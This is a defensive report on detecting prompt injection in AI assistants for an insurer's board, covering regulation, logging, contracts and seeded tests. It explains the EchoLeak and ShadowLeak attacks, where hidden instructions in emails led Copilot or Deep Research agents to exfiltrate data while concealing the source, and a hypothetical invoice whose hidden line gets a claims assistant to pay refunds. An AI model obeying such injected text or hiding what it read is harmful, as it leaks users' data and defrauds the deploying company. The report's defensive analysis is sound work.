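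Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim told Microsoft about the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in January 2025, Microsoft finalised the fix in May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

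Only Microsoft could repair the flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* tags it "exclusively-hosted-service", meaning the software runs on the provider's computers and customers have nothing to update. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything. Microsoft was in the best position to know, but customers had little way to check for themselves.

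### What a customer could have noticed

The email itself was the best clue. To make Copilot more likely to retrieve it, the researchers repeated their instructions under headings on many workplace topics, such as staff leave. A company might well find it suspicious that an outsider had sent it a guide to its own personnel procedures, but only if someone read the email. The wording looked harmless enough to get past a classifier built to detect such attacks.

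The customer could see less of what happened next. The email included an instruction never to refer to it, so Copilot may not have cited it as a source. The browser's request went to a Microsoft address, which passed it on to the researchers' server, so it would have looked like normal Microsoft traffic in the customer's network records.

The customer's audit log might have helped. Microsoft says such logs now include the user, the time, every file or email that Copilot read to produce its answer, and a flag for any item in which it detected an injection. The flag would presumably not have helped here, because the classifier had missed the email, but the list of items could have shown an investigator that Copilot had read an outside email just before it gave an odd answer.

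Even that record may have been unreliable. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* describes a flaw a researcher found in July 2025. When he asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the log did not show that Copilot had read the file. If emails were affected in the same way, the EchoLeak instruction not to mention the email could also have kept it out of the log. Neither Ravia nor Pistachio reports testing this combination.

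A similar attack called ShadowLeak left the customer with even less evidence. Researchers sent a crafted email to a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The agent ran on the provider's servers and sent the data out from there. The user's browser and the company's own monitoring might therefore have recorded nothing, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

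Customers had a better chance of limiting the damage than of detecting the attack, though the discoverers' accounts differ on what customers could have done. Ravia writes that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented it. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* blames Copilot's default configuration, and adds that customers can label sensitive data or configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Ignoring external emails would have closed this route, but it would also make Copilot much less useful to anyone who deals with customers. Labels are less restrictive, since according to Microsoft a customer can use them to stop Copilot from summarising particular files.

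EchoLeak strongly supports making the provider responsible for detection inside a finished product, because the provider could see the classifier, the model and the outgoing request, while the customer could see only an email and perhaps a line in a log. The argument is weaker for the insurer's claims assistant, because the insurer's own software makes the payment.

### Testing the provider's logs

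A deployer that relies on a provider's logs needs to know whether they are complete. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, describes tests by the monitoring company Datadog on Microsoft's tool for building agents. Microsoft's documentation listed the administrative changes that the tool records. In August 2025, Datadog found that four of them left no record:

- removing an agent's login requirement
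- changing the settings for its conversation log
- sharing the agent with other users
- publishing a new version

An attacker with editing rights could have opened an agent to the public, switched off its conversation log and extracted its data, and the security team would have had no record of it.

Microsoft repaired all four by October, but in November Datadog found that two were no longer producing records reliably. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog sells log monitoring, so it benefits from such findings, but a customer can easily repeat the test. The insurer can make each documented change to a spare agent, wait a day and check that the record has arrived. It should do this regularly, because the November failure came after a successful fix.

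### Privacy and the retention of prompts

Investigators would like to keep every prompt, document and reply for as long as possible. At 100,000 messages a day, six months of records would hold about 18 million, many with medical details, addresses or complaints about named people. Anyone who broke into that store would get far more than from hijacking one refund.

EU and UK data protection law allows an organisation to keep personal data only for as long as the purpose for holding it requires. Security is a legitimate purpose, but it doesn't justify keeping everything forever. Some products reduce the problem by recording less. For example, when an agent is built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's audit log records an identifier for each conversation but not the text, and Microsoft offers a separate product that tries to retrieve the text. This protects privacy but makes an investigation depend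 on a second system.

The insurer could keep different records for different periods. For instance, it might keep full text for 30 days, and identifiers, detector scores, tool calls and the list of documents read for seven months. It would keep the text of a flagged case until the investigation closed. A customer who read about the EchoLeak flaw in June and wanted to check what happened in January would have needed records about five months old. Under this schedule, the text would be gone, but the list of documents would still show which outside emails the assistant had read, and those emails might still be in the mailbox.

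Replacing account numbers with hashes, as OWASP suggests for sensitive values, needs care. A UK account number has eight digits, so anyone who obtained the log could quickly hash all 100 million possibilities and find the matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, provided the insurer stores the key separately from the log.

An AI office assistant's logs are also records of staff behaviour, because they show who asked what and when. An employer that reads them to find emails containing injected instructions could also use them to see who has been asking about redundancy pay. Employees need to know what the employer records and why, and in Germany a works council has a say over any technical system that can monitor staff. The insurer can let only the security team read the logs, forbid their use in performance reviews, and record every search that analysts make.

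A provider that has agreed to keep none of a customer's conversations can still score each message as it passes through. But it can't search last month's traffic for a newly discovered attack, or link sessions from different weeks, unless it keeps data such as scores or embeddings. A customer with such a contract therefore has to keep its own records or use something like Anthropic's new beta for these customers.

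### Contract terms

The Pistachio researcher reports that Microsoft fixed the audit log flaw in August 2025, rated it "important", and said it had no plans to tell customers. Customers might therefore have had gaps in their logs that they would not have known to look for. Microsoft does publish notices about some flaws it has already fixed. Its *CVE-2026-42824*, about a later Copilot flaw, states that customers don't need to do anything and that the notice is for transparency. A deployer that wants to hear about every relevant flaw needs a contract that requires the provider to disclose them.

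- The provider should send its detectors' alerts about the insurer's traffic to the insurer's security team within a stated time. Microsoft can already show alerts from Prompt Shields in its Defender portal.
- The insurer should be able to export its logs, including the source of each retrieved text and every tool call. Microsoft passes Copilot audit data to its security products once the customer turns on a connector.
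- The provider should report incidents within a fixed number of hours, including flaws it has already fixed and gaps in its logs. The contract has to define an incident, because Microsoft, for example, counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact. One that makes the assistant misstate what a policy covers might not qualify.
- The insurer should have permission to run seeded tests, in which it sends known attacks into the live system. Without permission, the provider may mistake the tests for real attacks and suspend the account.
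- The provider should announce changes to the model, its detectors and their thresholds early enough for the insurer to test again.
- During an incident, the provider should preserve relevant records on request and have someone available at any hour.

Microsoft keeps audit logs of other companies' AI applications for 180 days and charges for them by the number of records. Six months is 181 to 184 days, so a customer legally required to keep logs for at least six months would fall slightly short unless it exported them.

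A small insurer can't make a large provider rewrite its standard terms, but it can ask several sellers these questions before choosing one, and restrict what the assistant may do where the answers are poor.

### The EU AI Act

Suppose the insurer also has a branch in Dublin and so has to follow EU law. Under the AI Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The insurer is a deployer if it buys Copilot, but if it builds a claims assistant on a rented model, it may be the provider of that assistant, with the model company as a supplier.

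The main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance, but probably not an assistant for windscreen claims. The table shows what the amended Act requires for high-risk systems, based on the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Does it require detection of hostile inputs? |
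|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic recording of events | No, only recording |
| 13 | Provider | Tell deployers what level of robustness and cybersecurity to expect, and how to collect logs where relevant | No |
| 14 | Provider | Let human overseers notice anomalies and stop the system | Only as one possible cause of an anomaly |
| 15 | Provider | Make the system resilient to attack, with measures to "prevent, detect, respond to" attacks where appropriate | Yes, where appropriate |
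| 19 and 26(6) | Provider and deployer | Keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise | No |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system according to its instructions, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if it presents a risk | No, only monitoring |

Article 15 is the only one of these that explicitly requires detecting attacks. It covers "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which probably includes prompt injection, though the article doesn't name it. The phrase "where appropriate" lets the provider argue that restrictions make a detector unnecessary. A system that meets certain conditions under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, according to the official text (Council of the European Union, 2026).

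An insurer that is the provider of a high-risk system has this duty, even though only the model company can read the model state. Article 25 addresses this by requiring a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt from the requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

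A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights, so one stolen refund would not normally count.

None of the duties in the table applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline of 2 August. Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to define what compliance involves. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, which leaves providers of stand-alone systems three months to use it before their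 duties apply. Providers and deployers must already support their staff's understanding of AI.

### Rules for insurers

The insurer's more immediate duties come from financial regulation. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, issued an Opinion on AI in August 2025. Funds Europe reports that the Opinion adds no new legal requirements and excludes systems the AI Act classes as high-risk or prohibited. It therefore covers tools like the claims assistant. Its subjects include record-keeping, cyber security and human oversight (EIOPA, 2025). The Actuarial Association of Europe (2025) notes that insurers remain responsible for AI they buy from others, and that EIOPA suggests due diligence and contract clauses. An insurer therefore can't defend itself to its supervisor by blaming the provider's classifier.

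The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to most insurers since January 2025, sets a more explicit detection duty. It requires financial firms to have mechanisms that promptly detect anomalous activity in their computer systems, and to devote enough resources to monitoring for cyberattacks. The duty covers technology in general, so it does not specifically require the insurer to scan invoices for hidden text. But an insurer whose assistant paid the same fraudulent account forty times without anyone noticing would struggle to argue that it had complied. The Act also requires contracts with technology suppliers to provide for help during incidents, which strengthens the insurer's position in negotiations.

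### Technical standards

ETSI, a European standards body, sets baseline security requirements for AI in its standard EN 304 223. Operators are to log system and user actions and analyse the logs for anomalies and security breaches. Both developers and operators are to monitor the model's internal state where this would help them deal with threats. These requirements come closer to a duty to detect attacks than most of the AI Act does, but an operator could meet them by reading logs the next morning, after an attacker has already obtained a refund, for example. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes it binding.

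NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary too. It calls for monitoring after deployment and plans for responding to incidents, but doesn't prescribe a detector for hostile inputs. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Detection is one of that framework's six functions, so an organisation that already uses it can add prompt injection there.

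### State laws in the United States

Laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to large developers of the most advanced models, so they bind some providers but not the insurer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It defines such incidents in terms of death, injury, catastrophic risk or loss of control, so a hijacked claims assistant would not qualify.

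New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour limit for incident reports (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The Illinois law will also require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). These laws mainly cover managing severe risks and reporting incidents to the authorities, so an insurer that wants its provider to warn it about a vulnerability like EchoLeak will still have to require this in its contract.

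## Why boards cannot say whether they have the capability

The insurer's supervisor holds the company responsible for its claims assistant, even if another firm supplied the classifier. A director might therefore ask management whether, if a hostile invoice arrived tonight, the company would notice it in time to stop the payment. To answer yes with good reason, the company needs detectors, logs and staff that can do this, and the directors need evidence that they can. Surveys suggest that many organisations lack the detectors and logs. There is less direct evidence about what directors know, but it is also discouraging.

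### What organisations have

The problem predates chatbots. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) at Microsoft interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Nearly nine in ten organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, while its detailed results give 22 of 25 because three government bodies didn't answer satisfactorily. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem, and one security analyst said attacks on machine learning systems looked "futuristic".

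Recent surveys are larger, but most come from organisations with something to sell. *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (IANS, 2026) reports a survey of security chiefs by IANS, which advises them, and Artico Search, which recruits them. Okoone's *Better AI security today does not guarantee confidence about tomorrow* dates that survey to April and May. ISACA, which published *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system*, is a professional association that offers training and certificates. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports a survey by the training company SANS, with fourteen sponsors including Microsoft, Google and Datadog. HiddenLayer (2026) comes from a company that sells AI security. The exception is DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official UK survey with a random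 sample.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IANS | 113 security chiefs, April–May 2026 | Controls in use | 31% log and monitor prompts, 19% have prompt-injection detection and defences, 15% filter outputs |
| IANS | The same 113 | Adversarial testing of their AI systems | 71% have done none, and 37% say it isn't a priority |
| ISACA | 681 European professionals in audit, security, privacy and related work, 6–22 February 2026 | How quickly the organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident | 59% don't know, 21% say within half an hour |
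| Bromiley | 57 senior security leaders and a separate group of 536 practitioners, published July 2026 | The organisation's approach to AI risk management | 50% of leaders and 36% of practitioners report a formal programme |
| HiddenLayer | 250 IT and security leaders, published March 2026 | Whether the organisation had an AI security breach in the past 12 months | 31% don't know |
| DSIT and the Home Office | Random sample of 2,112 UK businesses, August–December 2025 | Whether those using, adopting or considering AI have practices to manage its cyber risks | 24% do |

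The most relevant figure for this report is the 19% with prompt-injection defences. IANS also found that 74% of AI environments draw data from external sources. If both figures cover the same organisations, at least 55% of them take in outside data without such defences. The sample wasn't random, and even a random sample of 113 answers would give the 19% a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

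ISACA's survey answers are better evidence that few organisations have practised a shutdown and told people the result than that most might let a compromised AI system run for over half an hour, as ISACA suggests. Respondents who don't know how long a shutdown takes may work in organisations that can do it quickly. At the insurer, a privacy officer may have no idea how to halt the claims assistant, while the analyst on duty could do it in minutes. Only 42% of the same respondents were confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, and 11% were completely confident.

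Bromiley calls the 14-point gap between leaders and practitioners a real difference in perception, because both groups saw the same wording. However, they were separate samples, so the leaders may work for better-organised companies. The gap is also uncertain because only 57 leaders responded, and its 95% confidence range runs from almost zero to about 28 points. Two other surveys make the gap more believable. In PwC's *Are companies thinking systematically about AI risk?* (2026), chief executives reported a formal approach at 51% of companies, close to the leaders' figure. The security company Heimdal surveyed 1,000 IT professionals and found that 29% of senior US executives thought their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level staff who manage it. In the UK the figures were 18% and 11%.

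The official UK survey has the best sample but the least specific question. Its 24% could include a company whose only practice is banning staff from pasting customer data into chatbots. The group also includes businesses that are only considering AI and have no AI systems to protect yet.

### Attacks made with AI and attacks on AI

Several of the most quoted figures concern attacks made with AI, rather than attacks on AI systems. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write a convincing email to the insurer's finance director is using AI to attack a person. The garage's hidden line is an attack on an AI system, and the garage needed no AI to write it. An insurer could be very good at detecting such emails and unable to detect a hidden line like the garage's.

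ISACA also reports, from the same 681 people, that 35% of European organisations can't say whether an AI-powered cyberattack has hit them. That figure concerns attacks made with AI, so it is weak evidence about hostile inputs. So is Bromiley's finding that 78% of organisations had seen confirmed or suspected AI-enabled attacks, because its list of techniques mixes attacks made with AI, such as deepfakes and phishing, with "adversarial attacks on AI models", which 42% reported.

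HiddenLayer's 31% figure is more relevant because it concerns breaches of AI systems themselves. But the source of these breaches that respondents reported most often was malware hidden in public model and code repositories, which a detector of hostile inputs is not designed to find.

### What directors themselves report

The respondents to all of these surveys were security staff or executives, who can describe the controls but not what the board understands. NACD, the US association of company directors, asked boards more directly in its *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025). Of 146 respondents, 62% said their board had set aside time for a full discussion of AI. Only 23% said it had audited where the company uses AI, and 6%, or nine respondents, said it had established metrics for management's reports. Without metrics, a board may still get useful reports on AI,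 but it can't easily compare one quarter with the next.

In the cybersecurity part of the survey, about 85% of 160 respondents seem to have agreed that their board was confident the organisation could respond effectively to a major cyber incident (NACD, 2025). That confidence may be justified for stolen passwords and ransomware, which companies have practised for, but not necessarily for hostile inputs to a claims assistant.

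A later survey suggests that the reporting problem persists. NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey*, which covered 192 people who serve on or support public company boards, found gaps between how boards discuss risk and the information they need to judge their organisation's resilience. In PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation*, 71% of directors name AI as the board capability most in need of strengthening.

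A more widely quoted figure deserves less weight because it comes from a survey of only 17 directors. IANS's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that 47% of boards, or eight directors, want better reporting on AI-driven risk. The true share among similar directors could be anywhere from about 23% to 72%. The release also reports that security chiefs get roughly 30 minutes with the board to cover every kind of cyber risk.

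The best evidence comes from APRA, the regulator of Australian banks, insurers and pension funds, which examined a group of the largest in late 2025 instead of polling them. APRA (2026) found that many boards were still developing the technical literacy to challenge management on AI risk. They relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries, without examining risks such as unpredictable model behaviour. APRA gives no counts, and smaller companies elsewhere may differ, but these were large firms in a closely supervised industry, so their boards were probably better informed than most.

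Nobody seems to have put the insurer director's question to a large sample of boards. The claim that most boards couldn't answer it is an inference from missing metrics and tests. The inference is fairly safe, because 71% of organisations have never run the test, so their boards can't have seen its results.

### Why the answer is missing

A company can't say whether it detects attacks on its AI systems if it doesn't know which systems it has. IANS found that 60% keep a register of approved AI tools but only 23% periodically audit their inventory. A register of approved tools omits whatever staff use without approval. BDO's *AI Resilience* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations claimed strong visibility of their AI agents and 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about, so at least half reported both. Some may have improved their visibility by finding those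 agents, but others probably overestimate it.

Suppliers can also add AI to software that the company already owns. Suppose the supplier of the insurer's document system adds a feature that summarises incoming letters. The feature reads every garage's invoices, but because the insurer has bought nothing new, nobody registers it or asks who checks its inputs. APRA observed that AI is increasingly embedded in software, platforms and developer tools, where customers may be unable to see which model the AI depends on or assess its security independently.

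Responsibility is often divided too. At the insurer, the claims department owns the assistant, the security team runs the classifier, the fraud team watches refunds and the purchasing department holds the supplier's contract. Each can truthfully report that its part works, even though nobody has tested whether a hidden line in an invoice produces a refund. In HiddenLayer's survey, 73% of respondents reported internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. One in five of ISACA's respondents didn't know who would be ultimately accountable if an AI system caused harm.

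What a board learns also depends on what management chooses to count. Policies are easy to count, and 66% of the security chiefs surveyed by IANS have one dedicated to AI, more than three times as many as have injection defences. Blocked messages are also easy to count. Suppose the insurer's board reads that the classifier blocked 1,200 messages last quarter, and that 60 of them proved hostile. The detection rate was 95% if attackers sent 63 hostile messages in total but 5% if they sent 1,200, and the report would look the same either way. A rise to 2,000 blocked messages next quarter could mean more attacks, a better detector or more false alarms.

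Official figures suggest that boards often get such counts. DSIT and the Home Office report that, among medium and large UK businesses that update their directors on cyber security, 66% include the types of attack detected and 61% the number of significant attacks detected. The survey's list of possible topics didn't include how many attacks the company misses. Security teams seldom measure this even for their own tools. Bromiley reports that 45% judge their AI security tools by time and cost saved, while 25% track the share of real threats the tools catch and 17% formally track the false alarm rate. Those tools use AI to find ordinary attacks, but a team that doesn't measure what they miss is unlikely to measure how many hostile invoices go undetected.

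A company with no measurements of its own may pass on its supplier's. One organisation told Siva Kumar and colleagues in 2020 that it used machine learning as a service and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Six years later, Bromiley found that 69% of organisations assess suppliers' AI risk, but 47% trust suppliers to manage that risk without an audit, up from 27% a year earlier. At least 16% therefore do both, so some of the assessments are probably questionnaires. Even if a supplier reports its detection rate honestly, that rate may not hold for the insurer's own traffic.

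The last difficulty is that a lack of alerts doesn't show whether the detector works. Suppose a quarter passes without an alert about the claims assistant. If attackers sent ten hostile invoices and the detector independently catches each with a probability of 95%, the chance of no alerts is 0.05^10, which is practically zero. If it catches each with a probability of only 5%, the chance is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If nobody attacked, a good detector and a useless one would both produce no alerts. The directors can conclude that if their detector is good, it didn't face many attacks, but they can't tell whether it is good. DSIT and the Home Office give a similar warning about their own statistics, which include only the attacks that organisations identified and were willing to report.

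So some of the 31% in HiddenLayer's survey who don't know whether they had a breach may understand their position better than those who answered no because they had seen no alerts.

### What directors' bodies recommend asking

Guidance for boards has become more specific, but it still asks about protection more than detection.

*Questions for Directors to Ask About AI* (Clinton and Kenyon, NACD, March 2025) suggests about fifty questions, none of which mentions prompt injection. *Discussion Guide for Board Decisions on AI* (Touhill, 2026) names prompt injection, jailbreaking and data poisoning. It appears in the cyber risk handbook that NACD publishes with the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group. Nelson wrote *Five AI risk signals boards can't afford to miss* (2026) for the Australian Institute of Company Directors, and *Governance of AI* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance,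 2025) sets out questions on strategy and risk.

| Guidance | What it would have the insurer's board ask for | What the board still might not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton and Kenyon | Whether red teams (testers who act as attackers) have examined the AI, and how management knows its supplier follows best practice | Whether the testers tried hidden instructions |
| Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance | How management addresses identified risks, and what monitoring and reporting supports the board | What the reports should measure |
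| Nelson | An inventory that includes AI inside suppliers' products, and quarterly reports on incidents and near misses | How many incidents nobody noticed |
| Touhill | Whether AI systems are hardened against prompt injection, and how the company tests and monitors them | What share of attacks the monitoring catches, and how quickly |

Touhill's guide comes closest to having boards ask whether their company could detect hostile inputs. It suggests asking whether the company's defences can detect and respond to attacks made with AI, how management knows, and how it tests them. Its separate question about prompt injection is whether the systems are hardened. A board could ask both questions, hear that the email filter catches deepfakes and that the claims assistant passed a security review, and still not know whether anyone would notice a prompt injection in an invoice. It would only need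 to ask Touhill's "How do we know?" about detecting attacks on the claims assistant as well.

Nelson's near misses, such as a refund that the payment software refuses or a hidden instruction that the assistant ignores, are useful because they show directors what nearly happened. But like other counts, a count of near misses leaves out any that nobody noticed.

### Whether boards need detector figures

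There is a reasonable argument that none of this belongs in a boardroom. Boards set the company's appetite for risk and judge results, while managers choose tools and thresholds. A director who hears that a classifier has a 92% detection rate cannot tell whether that is good, and may spend ten of the 30 minutes finding out. Managers who know that the board watches one number may also be tempted to choose easy tests. PwC says that directors needn't be AI experts, only fluent enough to oversee AI with confidence. APRA divides the work similarly. It expects boards to understand AI well enough to challenge management, and to oversee strategy, monitoring and clear triggers for action. It addresses its detailed expectations on security controls and testing to executives.

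Overseeing results works well when failures are visible. If the insurer's call centre stops answering, customers complain and the directors hear about it. But a successful injection can look like an ordinary paid claim, and reported fraud losses include only the fraud that is detected. The board would therefore see low losses whether the detector was stopping the attacks or missing them.

The insurer could measure losses independently by having auditors examine a random sample of the 18,000 or so refunds it makes each quarter. If one in a thousand is fraudulent and the auditors examine 300, there is a 74% chance that they find no fraud. The audit would reveal large losses but not small ones, and it wouldn't cover a leak of medical records.

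It would be sensible for management to handle thresholds, detector designs and false alarm rates. The board would see how much of the company's AI the detection covers, how often it catches hostile inputs in tests and how long the company takes to respond, and would decide whether the remaining gaps are tolerable. APRA's triggers also depend on figures like these, because management can't alert the board that detection has fallen below an agreed level unless someone measures it.

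### Evidence that would justify an answer

A board first needs to know which systems its detectors cover. Suppose the insurer has five systems that read text from outsiders, and its detectors cover three of them, which receive 60% of that text. If the detectors catch 95% of attacks on those three systems, and attacks are spread evenly across the text, the insurer catches 57% of all attacks. It may catch fewer, because an attacker who learns which systems have no detector will prefer to target them.

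The insurer can measure detection on the covered systems with seeded tests, in which it sends known attacks, as its contract with the provider should allow. Because the insurer knows which attacks it sent, it can count any that raise no alert as missed. A test on the claims assistant could run as follows.

1. Open test policies in invented names, and direct any refund to accounts that the insurer controls, so that no money leaves the company.
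2. Have someone who didn't build the detector write hostile invoices of several kinds, and keep a clean copy of each to check for false alarms.
3. Send them at random times, including nights and weekends. Tell only the system owner and one person who can stop the response before it reaches the police or a real garage.
4. Record when each invoice arrives, when a detector flags it, when an analyst recognises it and when the payment stops.
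5. Count a test as a success only if the payment stops in time.
6. Tell the analysts afterwards, and remove the tests from the fraud statistics.

Sixty tests a quarter take only 15 hours of an analyst's time, at 15 minutes each. They also reveal failures between teams. For example, a test fails if nobody reads the alert until 09:00, even though the classifier flagged the invoice at 02:00.

Management should report both the typical and the longest detection time, because an average can hide the failures. If staff find 18 attacks in five minutes each and two after 14 hours, the average is about an hour and a half, which is far from any of the actual times. The organisation should also time how long whoever is on duty takes to stop the assistant, in a separate drill. An organisation that had run this drill within the past year could answer ISACA's question about halting an AI system.

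The board also needs to hear about the known gaps, including systems without detectors, untested kinds of attack, and failed tests whose causes have not been fixed. Each gap needs an owner and a date, or a recorded decision to accept the risk.

### How much a clean result proves

Directors may take a perfect score as proof that the detector misses nothing. If there are no misses in n independent tests, the highest miss rate still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is

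highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A perfect score on 20 tests doesn't rule out a miss rate of about 14%, because a detector that misses 14% of attacks has a roughly 5% chance (0.86^20) of catching 20 in a row.

| Tests, all successful | The miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answers and is easier to do in a meeting.

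The limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. Twenty copies of one hidden line in different invoices are closer to one test than to twenty. A hundred varied invoices wouldn't show how well the detector handles a false telephone number in a reply, or an attacker who adapts after each failure. The insurer can replace some of the tests each quarter with new kinds of attack, but it should keep the rest unchanged so that it can tell whether a drop in detection is due to the detector getting worse or the test getting harder.

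Trends based on small samples are also unreliable. A detector that misses 5% of attacks overall will miss three or more in about 8% of 20-attack tests. If the number detected falls from 19 to 17, management should look at the individual failures before telling the board that detection has deteriorated.

### A one-page answer for the insurer's board

With invented results, management's answer to the director could look like this.

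*Would the company notice a hostile input to its AI systems in time to stop the harm?*

The organisation can usually detect hostile inputs aimed at obtaining refunds, but it detects those aimed at putting false information in replies to customers only about half the time. Management doesn't know whether it would detect hostile inputs to the letter summariser in the document system.

| System | Detection in place | Seeded tests this quarter | Main gap |
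|---|---|---|---|
| Claims assistant: refunds | Text classifier and refund rule | Stopped 57 of 60 before payment | Refunds to the customer's own account |
| Claims assistant: replies | Text classifier | Stopped 11 of 20 before sending | Fraudsters' telephone numbers |
| Staff office assistant | Supplier's classifier, plus a daily review of its log | Found 6 of 20, all after the assistant had answered | No way to stop an answer |
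| Letter summariser | Supplier's filter, which sends the company no alerts | None, because the contract doesn't allow them | No evidence of any kind |

The inventory lists these three products as the only ones that read text from outsiders. Internal audit last checked the inventory in October and found one product, the letter summariser, that nobody had registered.

The refund result is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 12% for attacks like those tested. In all three misses, a hidden line in the invoice got money for the customer who sent it. The payment limits cap such losses at £100 per claim and £5,000 a day. No test used an attacker who adapts to the company's defences, but an outside firm will run such a test in the spring.

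The refund rule holds a suspicious payment automatically. An analyst then reviewed the case within 9 minutes in half the tests. The slowest review, on a Sunday night, took 52 minutes. In an unannounced drill, the analyst on duty paused all refunds in 4 minutes and disabled the assistant's credentials in 11.

Management asks the board for two decisions:

- to accept the risk of false information in replies until 31 March, when the software will start to block any telephone number that isn't on the company's own list
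- to switch off the letter summariser for outside mail unless its supplier agrees by the same date to send alerts and allow tests

The chief operating officer is accountable for all four rows. She will tell the board before its next meeting if a drill takes longer than 30 minutes to pause refunds, or if the refund tests produce seven or more misses out of 60. If the true miss rate were 5%, that many misses would occur only about 3% of the time.
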